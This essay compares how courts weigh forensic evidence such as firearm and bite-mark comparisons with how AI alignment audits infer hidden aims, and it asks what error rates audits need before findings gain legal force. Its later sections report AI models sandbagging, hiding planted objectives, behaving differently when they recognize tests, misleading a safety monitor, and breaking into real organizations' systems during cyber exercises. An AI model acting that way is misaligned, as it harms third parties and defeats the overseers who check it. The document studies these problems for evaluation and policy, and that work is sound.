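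The majority doubted the low error rates in the two Ames studies because examiners had given so many inconclusive answers. Counting even one grade of inconclusive as an error raised the false positive rate for bullets in the second study from 0.7 to 10.1 percent of all answers. The majority also noted that accuracy varied between makes of gun and that nobody had comparable data for Taurus revolvers. The examiner had not compared the revolver with others from the same production run, so he could not be sure which marks were unique to it.

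The point about Taurus revolvers is strong, because an error rate applies only to material like that in the study. The argument from the 10.1 percent figure is weaker, because the figure counts pairs that examiners declined to call matches. The better reason for caution is that examiners might decline to call a match less often in real cases.

### The dissents and AFTE's reply

Justice Gould argued that the majority had treated PCAST's report as "gospel" but abandoned its method for calculating error rates. Leaving out inconclusive answers, as PCAST recommended, puts the false positive rates in both Ames studies below its suggested 5 percent ceiling. Gould also saw no evidence that examiners answered "inconclusive" just to avoid mistakes. In 2025, Scurich and colleagues published contrary evidence from Houston's blind tests, but it came from only three examiners.

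Gould was less persuasive on consistency. In the second Ames study, two examiners rarely gave the same answer about items from different guns. When Gould merged the three grades of inconclusive, agreement on these items rose to 54.6 percent. But when examiners in that study compared bullets from different guns, they excluded about a third and gave inconclusive answers for nearly all the rest. Two people answering at random in those proportions would agree about 54 percent of the time. Whether an examiner clears an innocent person's gun may therefore depend more on the examiner than on the marks. These results provide little evidence about the reliability of identifications, which were rare for items from different guns.

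Justices Hotten and Eaves also dissented. They thought the flaws in the method affected only how much weight jurors should give the testimony. All three dissenters objected that the majority had not deferred enough to the trial judge. The majority itself said the trial judge had acted "deliberately and thoughtfully".

AFTE's strongest objection was to the wording that the ruling seemed to require. "Consistent with" could describe two bullets whose fine marks correspond closely, but also two that share only class characteristics, which an examiner would call inconclusive. AFTE gave the example of a shooting by one of three police officers who carry the same model of gun. An identification could single out the officer who fired, whereas "cannot be excluded" would leave all three under suspicion. AFTE also knew of no study measuring an error rate for "consistent with".

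The court chose the vaguer wording to prevent overstatement, but that wording could also hide a strong result. In the first Ames study, counting all answers, examiners did not exclude the gun in 99.6 percent of same-source comparisons and 35 percent of different-source ones. A juror told only that the gun was not excluded would therefore have a result about three times as likely if the gun was the source as if it was not. An identification was about 98 times as likely if the gun was the source.

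In a longer rebuttal, AFTE noted that the first Ames study had since appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. Reports on the second also appeared in 2023. These publications weaken one of the majority's six reasons for exclusion, but critics still want outside researchers to have the second study's full data. AFTE also pointed out that David Faigman, a law school dean who had advised PCAST and was a defence witness in the case, once agreed with leaving out inconclusive answers. He later told another court that he had "made a mistake then", though his change of mind doesn't settle how to count inconclusive answers.

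### Whether limited wording changes verdicts

Judges who limit firearms examiners to saying "consistent with" assume that jurors will hear it as weaker than "identification". Garrett, Scurich and Faigman (2025), in *Ineffectiveness of the "Consistent with" Judicial Limitation on Forensic Firearm Identification Testimony*, concluded that the limitation does not work. Faigman and Scurich have both testified for defendants against firearms evidence, and the finding supports stricter limits. Experiments that find no difference can also miss small effects.

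The result is plausible, though. Cautious wording about a hair did not prevent Steven Avery's wrongful conviction, and "consistent with" leaves jurors to guess how many other guns would fit. AFTE cites a study of medical testimony in which people interpreted the phrase in several ways.

AFTE and the defence experts dislike the same phrase for opposite reasons. If the phrase neither informs jurors nor restrains them, judges have better options. They can exclude a method that has not been adequately tested, or allow the identification and tell jurors how often examiners made mistakes in tests. Jurors may not use those error rates well, but knowing them would at least correct the belief that examiners make one mistake in a million comparisons.

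### The 2023 amendment

The federal judiciary's rules committee was already working on the problem of judges treating reliability as a question of "weight" for the jury before the Maryland ruling. In 2022 its chair, Judge Patrick Schiltz, criticized judges who did this and presumed that expert testimony was admissible. The amended Rule 702 took effect in December 2023 and made two main changes.

Since the 2023 change, Rule 702 has stated that the side calling an expert must persuade the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets every requirement, a standard called preponderance of the evidence. In an explanatory note, the committee wrote that the many rulings treating an expert's basis and application of a method as questions of weight were "an incorrect application" of the rules.

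Second, the expert's opinion must reflect a reliable application of the method to the facts. A judge must therefore examine the conclusion as well as the procedure. An examiner who follows every step correctly is still not allowed to claim more than the method supports.

The note specifically addresses forensic examiners. It says that if their method is subjective, they should avoid claiming "absolute or one hundred percent certainty", and judges should receive an estimate of the method's error rate where possible.

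The judge must find it more likely than not that the method is reliable. This doesn't mean that a method need only be right more than half the time, because the rule does not define how accurate a reliable method must be. Two judges can both follow the rule and disagree about the same study if one accepts PCAST's 5 percent ceiling on error rates and the other wants a much lower rate.

### Firearms rulings since the amendment

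Federal judges continued to admit identifications after the amendment. In February 2024 a judge in Virginia rejected a challenge to a firearms examiner and required only that the testimony follow the Department of Justice's approved wording, which still allows an identification. A judge in Washington, D.C., had done the same in 2020. In November 2023, days before the amendment took effect, a New Mexico judge barred the terms "match" and "consistent with". These rulings are too few to show the amendment's effect, but they suggest that what an examiner may say still depends heavily on the judge.

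State courts also remain divided. Maryland's intermediate appeals court has applied Abruquah to cartridge cases as well as bullets. In *Anton Harris v. State of Maryland* (2024), prosecutors cited 19 additional studies. Stuckey reports that the court found them inadequate because none tested repeatability or reproducibility and they reported false positive rates of 10 percent or more. In *James Dunbar, Shamar Jerry, William Thornton v. State of Maryland* (2025), the court reversed two defendants' convictions even though their lawyers had not requested a hearing on reliability. A month later, it upheld testimony that one unknown gun could not be excluded as the source of ammunition from two shootings.

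A Connecticut judge considered 21 newer studies in 2024 and reached the opposite conclusion. The judge found error rates well below 5 percent, saw no problem with leaving inconclusive answers out of the error count, and allowed testimony of an identification to a "reasonable degree of certainty". The federal committee had just warned forensic experts against a similar phrase. Courts will keep reading the research differently until they agree on how to treat inconclusive answers.

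In 2025 a Colorado appeals court upheld an identification partly because the examiner had admitted that it was subjective. The court treated any shortcomings as a question of weight. The federal committee had rejected that approach, but Colorado applies its own standard.

The Oregon Court of Appeals was stricter in May 2025, holding that prosecutors had not shown AFTE's method to be scientifically valid, so the trial court should not have let the jury hear the identification as scientific evidence. In the same defendant's federal case, the judge had limited the examiner to class characteristics in 2020.

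Only one court has excluded firearm identification entirely, according to Stuckey. A judge in Cook County, Illinois, did so under Frye in February 2023, but a successor in the same case, also applying Frye, vacated the ruling in December 2024 and declared the method generally accepted.

### Bite marks and the weight of old rulings

Judges have had few recent chances to rule on new bite-mark testimony, because police and prosecutors now seldom use it. Most disputes concern old convictions. In 2016 California's supreme court granted relief to William Richards after finding that a dentist's trial testimony had been materially false. In April 2025 a Louisiana judge threw out Jimmie Duncan's murder conviction in a case from the 1990s.

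The National Academies trace how a mistaken identification helped bite-mark evidence spread. In 1988 West Virginia's supreme court became the first to declare bite-mark analysis so generally accepted that nobody needed to prove it in each case. It relied on a Wisconsin ruling against Robert Lee Stinson, whom DNA exonerated in 2009. Other state supreme courts followed West Virginia's. American courts could have been more sceptical, since Australian courts had rejected bite-mark evidence in two cases in the 1980s. Some American courts have continued to admit it by citing precedent.

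### Guidance for federal judges

The National Academies and the Federal Judicial Center published the fourth edition of their handbook for judges in December 2025. Its chapter on feature comparison says judges can admit, exclude or limit the testimony. It does not tell them to exclude firearms or handwriting evidence, but it advises them to exclude opinions that do not satisfy every part of the amended rule. It also suggests they may need to reconsider earlier decisions that left reliability to the jury.

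The chapter separates three questions that judges often merge: whether the method works, whether the witness is competent, and whether the witness applied the method properly in this case. A long career alone is not enough to settle any of them. To decide the third, judges can look at the examiner's notes, any steps the laboratory took to limit bias, and the condition of the samples, since a reliable method may still be unsuitable for a badly smudged fingerprint.

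The chapter also warns judges not to assume that published standards make a method reliable. OSAC keeps a registry of standards that it considers technically sound, and lawyers may cite a listing to satisfy the Daubert factor on standards. In 2020 three scientists who served on OSAC called some of these standards "vacuous" because they required laboratories to have procedures without specifying what the procedures should achieve. Members of the board that wrote the standards replied that the documents were an improvement and could be revised. They may be right, but a laboratory can comply fully with such a standard without anyone learning how often its examiners are wrong.

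## Whether audits of AI intentions can be tested against known answers

Firearm examiners infer from marks on metal which gun made them. People who audit artificial intelligence similarly infer a model's aims from its behaviour. An alignment audit investigates whether a model has hidden aims or behaviours that its developer did not want. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) note in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* that developers audit their most advanced models before release. PCAST asked how often forensic examiners are wrong, and the same question applies to these auditors.

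### What an alignment audit claims

Most of these audits concern language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to answer whatever a user writes. The auditor gives the model questions or tasks, called prompts, and studies its responses. Some auditors also examine the calculations inside the model or retrain it. A small change in a prompt can greatly change the response, so auditors try many versions.

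The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an automated audit in which a second AI model acts as the auditor. The auditor gives the audited model a task and a chance to weaken some control over itself, though the task does not require this. Each attempt receives a grade from 1 to 10, and grades of 7 or more count as violations. Several models scored zero in a scenario about copying themselves elsewhere. In the transcripts that the developers read, those models had not noticed that a shutdown would cut their work short, so their scores do not show what they would have done if they had.

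An auditor might report that a model disabled a monitor in three of 20 attempts, and anyone with the records could check this. The claim that the model is trying to escape human control is much stronger, because it covers why the model acted and what it would do in untested situations.

### Known guns and planted behaviours

When the Ames researchers fired a pistol, they knew for certain which pistol had marked the cartridge case. Audit researchers try to create known answers by training an existing model further on material that instils an unwanted behaviour. They then ask auditors to find the behaviour. They call the altered model a "model organism", by analogy with laboratory animals.

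Researchers who plant a behaviour in a model know what they trained it on, but they can't be sure what it learned. Kane and colleagues checked 13 model organisms from AuditBench, a public collection. They decided in advance that, to pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour in more than half of its responses to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than the original model did. Only seven passed. One that failed was supposed to favour Russia's geopolitical interests subtly. If an auditor examined that model and found nothing, the result would count as a miss, although there may have been little to find. Firearms studies do not have this problem, because the researchers know which pistol fired each bullet even if it left poor marks.

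Even a model that passes may have learned only a habit. For example, a model trained on answers that favour Russia might repeat their slant without having a goal that would guide it in new situations.

A pistol in a study is also the same kind of object as one in a murder case, but nobody knows whether an aim that arose by accident would resemble a planted one. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses planted cases because the true answer for naturally occurring misalignment is often unknown. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues acknowledge in *AuditBench* (2026) that planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find, because narrow training changes only a small part of a model. Results can also depend strongly and unpredictably on how researchers trained the model organism, according to research cited in *How to train your model organism* (2026). Prasanna, Tay and Westover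 point out in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) that no existing model organism reliably uses strategy to evade audits, so auditors have not been tested on the kind of model that worries them most.

### How often auditors find what researchers planted

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game with four teams of human investigators. The researchers had trained a model to exploit flaws in the program that scored its answers, and to conceal that it did so. Three of the four teams found the planted objective, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. If the teams' results were independent, the true success rate could be from about 19 to 99 percent. All four teams also examined the same model, so their results are weak evidence of how they would do with another.

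AuditBench is much larger, with 56 models. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations, and praising only the work of researchers from one AI company. They planted each behaviour in four models, using two ways of instilling it and two ways of training the model not to confess.

The investigator was an AI model that could chat with the target and use one other tool in each investigation. It examined every target 16 times with each tool and ended each investigation with ten guesses. Another AI model counted the investigation as a success if any guess described the planted behaviour.

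| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus an adjustment to the target's internal calculations meant to make it honest | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus summaries from another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus many openings that the target had to continue as its own answer | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus many prompts that made the target write the user's side of a conversation | 53.2% |
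| Chat, plus many passages of plain text for the target to continue | 58.0% |

Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target model. Models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it were easier to audit than models that had learned it from example conversations. Detection was also harder when training explicitly penalized confessions instead of only showing the model better answers. Averaged over the tools, investigators succeeded 51 percent of the time with the easiest group of models and 22 percent with the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

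Some failures came from the investigator, which often ignored a useful tool or drew the wrong conclusion from relevant evidence. Targets adjusted to be more honest often falsely confessed to misconduct, and the investigator then pursued these confessions.

The scoring was generous. An auditor who knew the list of 14 behaviours could name ten at random and succeed 71 percent of the time. The AI investigator searched without such a list, so its results show some ability. But every target had a planted behaviour, and the investigator was told to identify it. Like a firearms test that always includes the right gun, AuditBench cannot show what an auditor would report when there is nothing to find.

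### Clean models and false accusations

Measuring an auditor's false positive rate requires clean models, which have none of the planted behaviour the auditor is looking for. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) included clean models in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* and contrasted their game with the one by Marks and colleagues on this point. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test of ability. One team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and its partners prepared five models, two sandbagging and three clean, and another team had to tell them apart.

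After up to 160 hours of work, the investigators had classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one sandbagging model and wrongly flagged all three clean ones, a false positive rate of 100 percent, although with only three clean models the true rate could be as low as 29 percent. When they could also retrain the models, they classified two of the five correctly. Taylor and colleagues do not claim to have measured an error rate from so few models.

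The clean models had been given harmless habits to make them look suspicious. One used too many double negatives and another sometimes switched languages. The investigators tended to treat such oddities as evidence of sandbagging.

Of several 2026 studies that provide further evidence on false accusations, the closest in design to a black-box study is *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026). Its 25 participants judged records of research projects rather than models. At one threshold, they flagged 51 percent of the sabotaged records and 31 percent of the honest ones, so a flag was about 1.6 times as likely for a sabotaged record as for an honest one. The corresponding ratio for an identification in the first Ames study was about 98.

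Prasanna and colleagues tested an automated auditor on a model with no planted behaviour. The auditor read 50 of the model's answers at a time and had to either describe a hidden behaviour or conclude that there was none. It wrongly reported a hidden behaviour in 47, 51 or 92 percent of attempts, depending on the instructions the model had received. The 92 percent rate occurred when the instructions forbade the model to deny having a goal. The model usually made one up, often about keeping users engaged, and the auditor accepted it. All the attempts used the same model, so the percentages may not apply to others.

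The auditor's instructions may also matter, since *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) finds that the context an automated auditor receives can affect what it draws out of a model.

A tool can help investigators find more planted behaviours and still produce many false positives. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on that makes a model describe what it has learned. Investigators using it succeeded on 59 percent of AuditBench attempts, compared with 53 percent for the next-best tool in that comparison. But when the researchers attached it to models without the behaviours it had been trained to report, it often reported them anyway. Something like sandbagging appeared in 33 percent of its reports on the two sandbagging models from the UK game, and in 16 percent of its reports on comparable models that were not sandbagging.

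It is also somewhat unclear what counts as clean, because Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the original model's own quirks before planting new ones. If an auditor reports a behaviour that was not planted, the answer key is therefore not enough to determine whether the report is a false accusation or a real discovery.

### Whether anyone has confirmed examples of deception

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), who work at the AI developer Google DeepMind, argue that the shortage of known answers is the main obstacle to detecting deception. They are concerned with strategic deception, in which a model tries to create a false belief to bring about some outcome. Testing a detector requires examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest, but to apply those labels they must know the model's beliefs and goals.

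A stick insect misleads birds without intending anything, and a dog may whine at the door only because whining has got it into the garden before, whereas a bluffing poker player thinks about what an opponent will believe. Smith and colleagues ask which of these a misleading model resembles, and find the answer unclear in several well-known examples.

One model learned to summarize loan applications in a setting that rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities and penalized it for mentioning nationality. It began describing applicants from the other countries more critically, which the monitor did not detect. The model may have planned this, or training may have left it with a reflex to write harshly about some applicants.

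Other examples may be play-acting. In a test called MASK, a model plays a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the president. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that all was well, but it also described its posture and steady voice, as if writing a story. MASK scores the answer as dishonest, although an actor who speaks false lines on stage deceives nobody. The same doubt applies to a widely used scenario in which a model plays a stock trader, acts on an inside tip and denies it to its manager.

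A prompt may also change what the model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, it was very hard to persuade otherwise. After the MASK prompts, by contrast, telling it to stop playing a role almost always worked. If the Qwen prompt changed Gemini's belief about itself, its claim to be Qwen was false but honest.

Smith and colleagues considered five ways around the problem and found each of them useful but insufficient:

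- Researchers could look for statements the model knows to be false, without asking about its motive. They would still have to establish what it knows.
- They could rely on the reasoning that many models write out before answering. This identifies only deception that the model puts into words, and a detector tested on such cases might merely recognize the words.
- They could plant a false belief or a habit of lying. Training may produce a reflex instead, and checking whether a planted belief took hold is as difficult as checking any other belief. Training the model to hide the belief makes the check harder still.
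- They could study misleading behaviour that arises naturally. It is more realistic, but it usually has even more possible explanations.
- They could hope that a detector that works on simple cases will also work on strategic deception. It might, but nobody could confirm this without confirmed examples of strategic deception.

This argument is persuasive about intentions but weaker about behaviour. Taylor and colleagues could prove that their sandbagging models were underperforming, because each scored at least ten percentage points higher on some test when it received a secret password. That answer is nearly as certain as knowing which pistol fired a bullet. However, the higher scores do not show that either model was trying to fool anyone. Taylor and colleagues call such models an imperfect stand-in for strategic underperformance.

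Intention could still be tested. Smith and colleagues suggest changing the situation and seeing whether the behaviour changes as expected for a particular belief or goal. For example, a dog that keeps whining when its owner is plainly unconvinced is probably following a habit. Enough of these experiments could justify a label, but researchers would have to do them for each example, and two explanations may fit every result.

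### Apes, anecdotes and observed incidents

Researchers call an AI system's covert pursuit of unintended aims "scheming". *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and her trainers took this as evidence that she could combine words creatively. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers unconsciously prompted the signs they hoped to see.

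Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute think that much scheming research repeats these mistakes. They criticize it for relying on striking anecdotes, lacking comparison groups, using vague theories, and describing models as if they had human motives. In one chess study, researchers counted some unexpected moves as attempts to cheat, though they may just have been bad moves. In an early study of sandbagging, the researchers had instructed or trained the models to underperform, so the results may show only that models follow instructions. Summerfield and colleagues also suggest repeating alarming experiments with a mundane scenario, because a model given conflicting orders about shutting down may waver for the same reason as one given conflicting advice about which dessert to recommend.

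Comparison groups can change the interpretation of a result. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in this field, reports that when researchers trained models on two harmless sets of preferences, 5.9 and 4.5 percent of the models' coherent answers counted as misaligned. An earlier study that used deliberately harmful code had found 4.0 percent. Either harmless training can also cause misalignment, or the scoring picks up something other than misalignment. A study that used only harmful code could not have distinguished these possibilities.

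Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, accept several of these criticisms and offer a different kind of evidence. They searched more than 183,000 records of conversations with AI systems that users posted on X and identified 698 incidents related to scheming between October 2025 and March 2026. In some, coding programs got around safeguards against deleting files, and users lost important work. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose 1.7-fold.

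These incidents are evidence that misbehaviour also occurs outside contrived experiments. They do not provide the ground truth needed to test audits, because the researchers inferred scheming from the same kind of record that an auditor reads. The researchers also counted misbehaviour that involved no concealment. Like a count of exonerations, the total cannot be turned into a rate, because the researchers searched for posts about suspicious behaviour and nobody knows how many uneventful conversations took place.

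### Models that recognize a test

An AI model may respond differently when a prompt looks like a test, whereas a pistol marks a bullet the same way whether or not anyone is studying it. Recognizing a test may have affected the examiners in Houston, and in an AI audit it can also affect the model being examined.

Smith and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro who had probably written various prompts. It often guessed an AI safety researcher for the MASK scenarios, but rarely for prompts from real users. Larger and newer models generally found the MASK scenarios less believable. Smith and colleagues note that asking the question may itself have made the models suspicious. Summerfield and colleagues add that a model that can sort test transcripts from ordinary ones does not necessarily know when it is being tested itself. For an audit, it matters whether the model's behaviour changes, and Shaffer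 Shane and colleagues cite experiments in which it did when prompts contained signs of a test.

With this problem in mind, Kane and colleagues built five model organisms by training models to misbehave only when told that nobody would review their answers. They paired each with a clean model that behaved well in every situation. Ten methods of questioning failed to distinguish the two models in each pair. The researchers then retrained a small part of each model on open examples of the suspected behaviour. In all five pairs, the model that already had the hidden behaviour adopted it faster.

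The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. An extensive search had found prompts that made one version of Qwen falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out or recommend hard drugs. When the researchers retrained 5 percent of the model's adjustable settings, it made false claims at 64 percent of the level produced by full retraining. The figure for each of the other two behaviours was zero.

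This is promising because the auditor does not have to find the situation that triggers the behaviour. But the auditor must still guess which behaviour to look for, and Kane and colleagues did not compare their method with others in a realistic audit. They also did not set a cut-off for saying a model has a hidden behaviour, so the method does not yet have a false positive rate.

### Many tests of one family

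AuditBench tested each tool in 16 investigations of each of 56 models, or 896 in total. These investigations are not independent, because all 56 models in the main results are modified versions of one model, Meta's Llama 3.3, and have only 14 behaviours among them. If the investigations were independent, a success rate of 57 percent would be accurate to within about 3 percentage points. But suppose a tool always exposed eight of the behaviours and never the other six. It would also succeed 57 percent of the time, but the evidence would amount to 14 results, and its success rate on new behaviours could be anywhere from 29 to 82 percent. Even that range would apply only to models built on Llama.

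In AuditBench, one version of Anthropic's model Claude wrote the example conversations used to plant behaviours, and another version investigated. Models from the same developer may overlook the same things, so repeating an audit with a model from another developer would be a better check than repeating it with the same model.

Sixteen clean copies of one model provide much less evidence than 16 clean models with separate origins. An auditor would have to examine 59 independent clean models without falsely accusing any of them to bring the upper confidence bound on the audit's false positive rate below 5 percent, the ceiling PCAST suggested for forensic methods. There are probably not 59 large models with truly separate origins.

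## What to require before an AI audit finding has legal force

In September 2026 the AI developer Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, in which it tried to explain why its Claude models had broken into real organizations' computer systems. Regulators and courts may soon have to weigh audit findings like this one about models' motives.

### Anthropic's judgment of its own models

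All four incidents happened during exercises in which a model had to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. An internal research model broke into other organizations' systems after its own target shut down. The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic studied in less depth.

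Anthropic first described three of the incidents in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It called them closer to operational failures and said the models seemed to believe their targets were part of a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models were reckless and had interpreted evidence in a biased way, but had not tried to conceal what they did. It also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements. The transcripts had not changed, so the judgment about motives depended heavily on how investigators analysed them.

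The evidence of bias comes from comparing Mythos 5's judgments with those of separate copies of the model. Investigators showed the copies the results of its commands one at a time, and the copies judged 79 percent of them to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly reached that conclusion for only 1 percent of its actions. Part of the gap may exist because the copies had to say whether each result looked real, while the original model could ignore the issue. But the original model attributed 72 percent of the results to a simulation, so this difference can't explain most of the gap.

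To test for recklessness, investigators edited the transcripts and reran the models from the point of each edit. They added signs that the target was real just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan. The share of runs in which it identified the target as real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only a flat statement that the target was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. Opus 4.7 had already identified its target as real. It acted against the target in about 69 percent of unedited runs, and in 23 percent when investigators added a notice denying it permission.

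These experiments are the best evidence in the assessment because they change one thing and test whether the model's behaviour changes, as Smith and colleagues had recommended. But an edited transcript may not reproduce the original situation, and a model may continue harmful behaviour simply because the transcript already contains it.

Anthropic offers less support for its finding of no concealment, which seems to rest mainly on a review of the models' actions and written reasoning. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27 percent of its answers when investigators told it that the answers were private, and in 13 percent otherwise. Tools that translate a model's internal calculations into words also suggested doubts that the model had not written down, though Anthropic warns that these tools can invent explanations. The finding is fairly convincing as a claim that the models did not hide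 their actions, but much weaker as a claim that they were candid about their beliefs.

Nobody has measured how often any of these methods misjudges a motive. That would take incidents whose motives researchers already knew. Anthropic did get a small check on its search for incidents when it filtered 481 million transcripts down to 9.2 million, had Claude review those, and found all four known incidents again. With only four cases, the search's sensitivity could still be as low as 47 percent. The four may also have been easy to find, since earlier searches had already found them.

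Anthropic's staff made these judgments about their own company's models. AI models graded much of the evidence, and the staff could not check every grade. A finding of no concealment helps the company, so it needs an outside check more than a finding of recklessness, which embarrasses the company. METR, an independent evaluator, has agreed to investigate and will have access to transcripts and employees for at least eight weeks.

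An AI grader can also be misled by the model it is judging. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's claims that everything was simulated, and about 50 percent when investigators removed those claims. A fingerprint examiner who knows a colleague's answer before checking a print faces a similar risk, though Anthropic does not draw this comparison.

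### Where a finding could have legal effect

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that three bills in the US Congress would let the government block a dangerous model. A court or the European Commission could also act on an audit finding.

| Law or proposal | Who would test the model | What a finding could lead to | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside AI companies | A blocked release | Discussion draft |
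| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Refusal of the approval that every advanced model would need | Proposed |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organizations | A blocked release, but without binding federal safety standards | Proposed, in revised form |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission or experts it appoints | Restriction or withdrawal of a model | In force |
| Federal Rule of Evidence 707 | Whoever produced the AI output | Evidence for a jury | Postponed |

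The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. In a lawsuit over something like the Mythos 5 incident, both sides might want to use an audit. Most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

Anthropic has a stake in these laws. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, writes that a draft bill the company circulated to lawmakers would arguably make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release.

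CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recounts that the European Union changed its AI Act to cover generative models. Articles 92 and 93 of the act allow the Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model and, where necessary, to have the developer restrict or withdraw it. The Commission can also ask for measures to reduce a risk if its evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern". The act does not set a maximum error rate for the evaluations used to substantiate a concern.

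Audits are coming before any of the American bills has become law. Six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have promised the White House that they will hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The promise is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. California, New York and Illinois have also passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares.

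### Proposed Rule 707

If an auditor testifies in a federal trial, Rule 702 requires the judge to check that the auditor's methods are reliable. But a party might offer an AI system's output directly, or call a technician who ran the program without knowing how well it works. The federal judiciary's evidence committee drafted Rule 707 to cover these cases. It would apply the same reliability requirements to AI output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it.

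*Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Judge Furman, 2026) sets out the draft rule as the committee revised it in May. The side offering a system's output would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional cases, other proof could be enough, such as convincing validation tests and studies that show a low error rate. Under the draft note, judges should consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, and whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested it.

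These questions closely resemble PCAST's. The committee's examples are programs that compare artworks or recognize faces, but the rule would seem to cover grades from an automated alignment audit too. The draft does not define a low error rate, so judges could disagree about the same AI audit, as they have about the firearms studies.

The rule may never take effect. Some commenters on an earlier draft thought the rule premature, while the American Civil Liberties Union and others said that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts. The committee decided in May to consult technology experts before going further, and its parent committee also declined to act in June, according to the law firm Proskauer. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that the rule could not take effect for more than three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys,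 Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's wider project on AI rules.

Even if the judiciary adopts Rule 707, the rule will govern trials, not regulators' decisions. The commerce secretary could therefore block a model because of a finding that a judge would not let a jury hear.

### How often a positive finding would be right

Suppose 2 percent of models have a hidden aim. An auditor checks for it with a sensitivity of 75 percent and a false positive rate of 5 percent, and always gives a definite answer. Out of 1,000 models, 20 have the aim, and the auditor flags 15 of them. The auditor also flags 5 percent of the other 980, or 49. Only 15 of the 64 flagged models have the aim, so a positive finding is right about 23 percent of the time.

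These rates are invented, and they are better than some that researchers have measured. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues measured how well people spot sabotage in research records. At the rates they found, if 2 percent of records were sabotaged, about 3 percent of flags would be correct.

A second audit could help a great deal. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, a model that failed both audits would have the aim about 82 percent of the time. But auditors who use the same tools, or AI graders from the same developer, may make the same mistakes, and then the second audit would add much less.

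Lowering the false positive rate to 1 percent would make a single positive finding correct about 60 percent of the time. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 percent, an auditor would have to examine 299 independent clean models without making a false accusation. One false accusation would raise the number to 473. No auditor can run this test today, because too few models have separate origins.

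### Three positions on unvalidated findings

PCAST held that forensic testimony should have no legal weight in court until someone has measured the method's error rates. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (Tamim and Khan, 2026) applies a similar standard to the hidden signals that some AI systems put in their text. Extending this standard to alignment audits is an inference, but the history of bite-mark evidence supports it, since a weak audit method could become established through precedent as bite-mark evidence did.

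Measuring the error rates of AI audits might take many years or prove impossible. A regulator who ignored every unvalidated audit would have to treat a model that had repeatedly disabled its monitors the same as one that never had. Records of what a model did can be reliable even if nobody can establish why it did it. The argument for requiring measured error rates is therefore more convincing for claims about motives than for claims about conduct.

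Another position is that a finding's weight should depend on its use. PCAST accepted that police may follow leads from exploratory methods during an investigation, but required validated methods for evidence that prosecutors present in court. By analogy, an unvalidated audit could justify further tests or a demand for transcripts, while a fine or a permanent ban would require known error rates. None of the bills' sponsors or AI researchers cited here makes this argument, though Anthropic used its own findings similarly when it added new tests to its pre-release audits.

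A mistaken investigative lead was enough to put Brandon Mayfield in custody, which shows a risk of this approach. A temporary delay to a model's release could also become indefinite if the developer had no way to disprove the finding. A graded system would need time limits and a right to an independent second audit.

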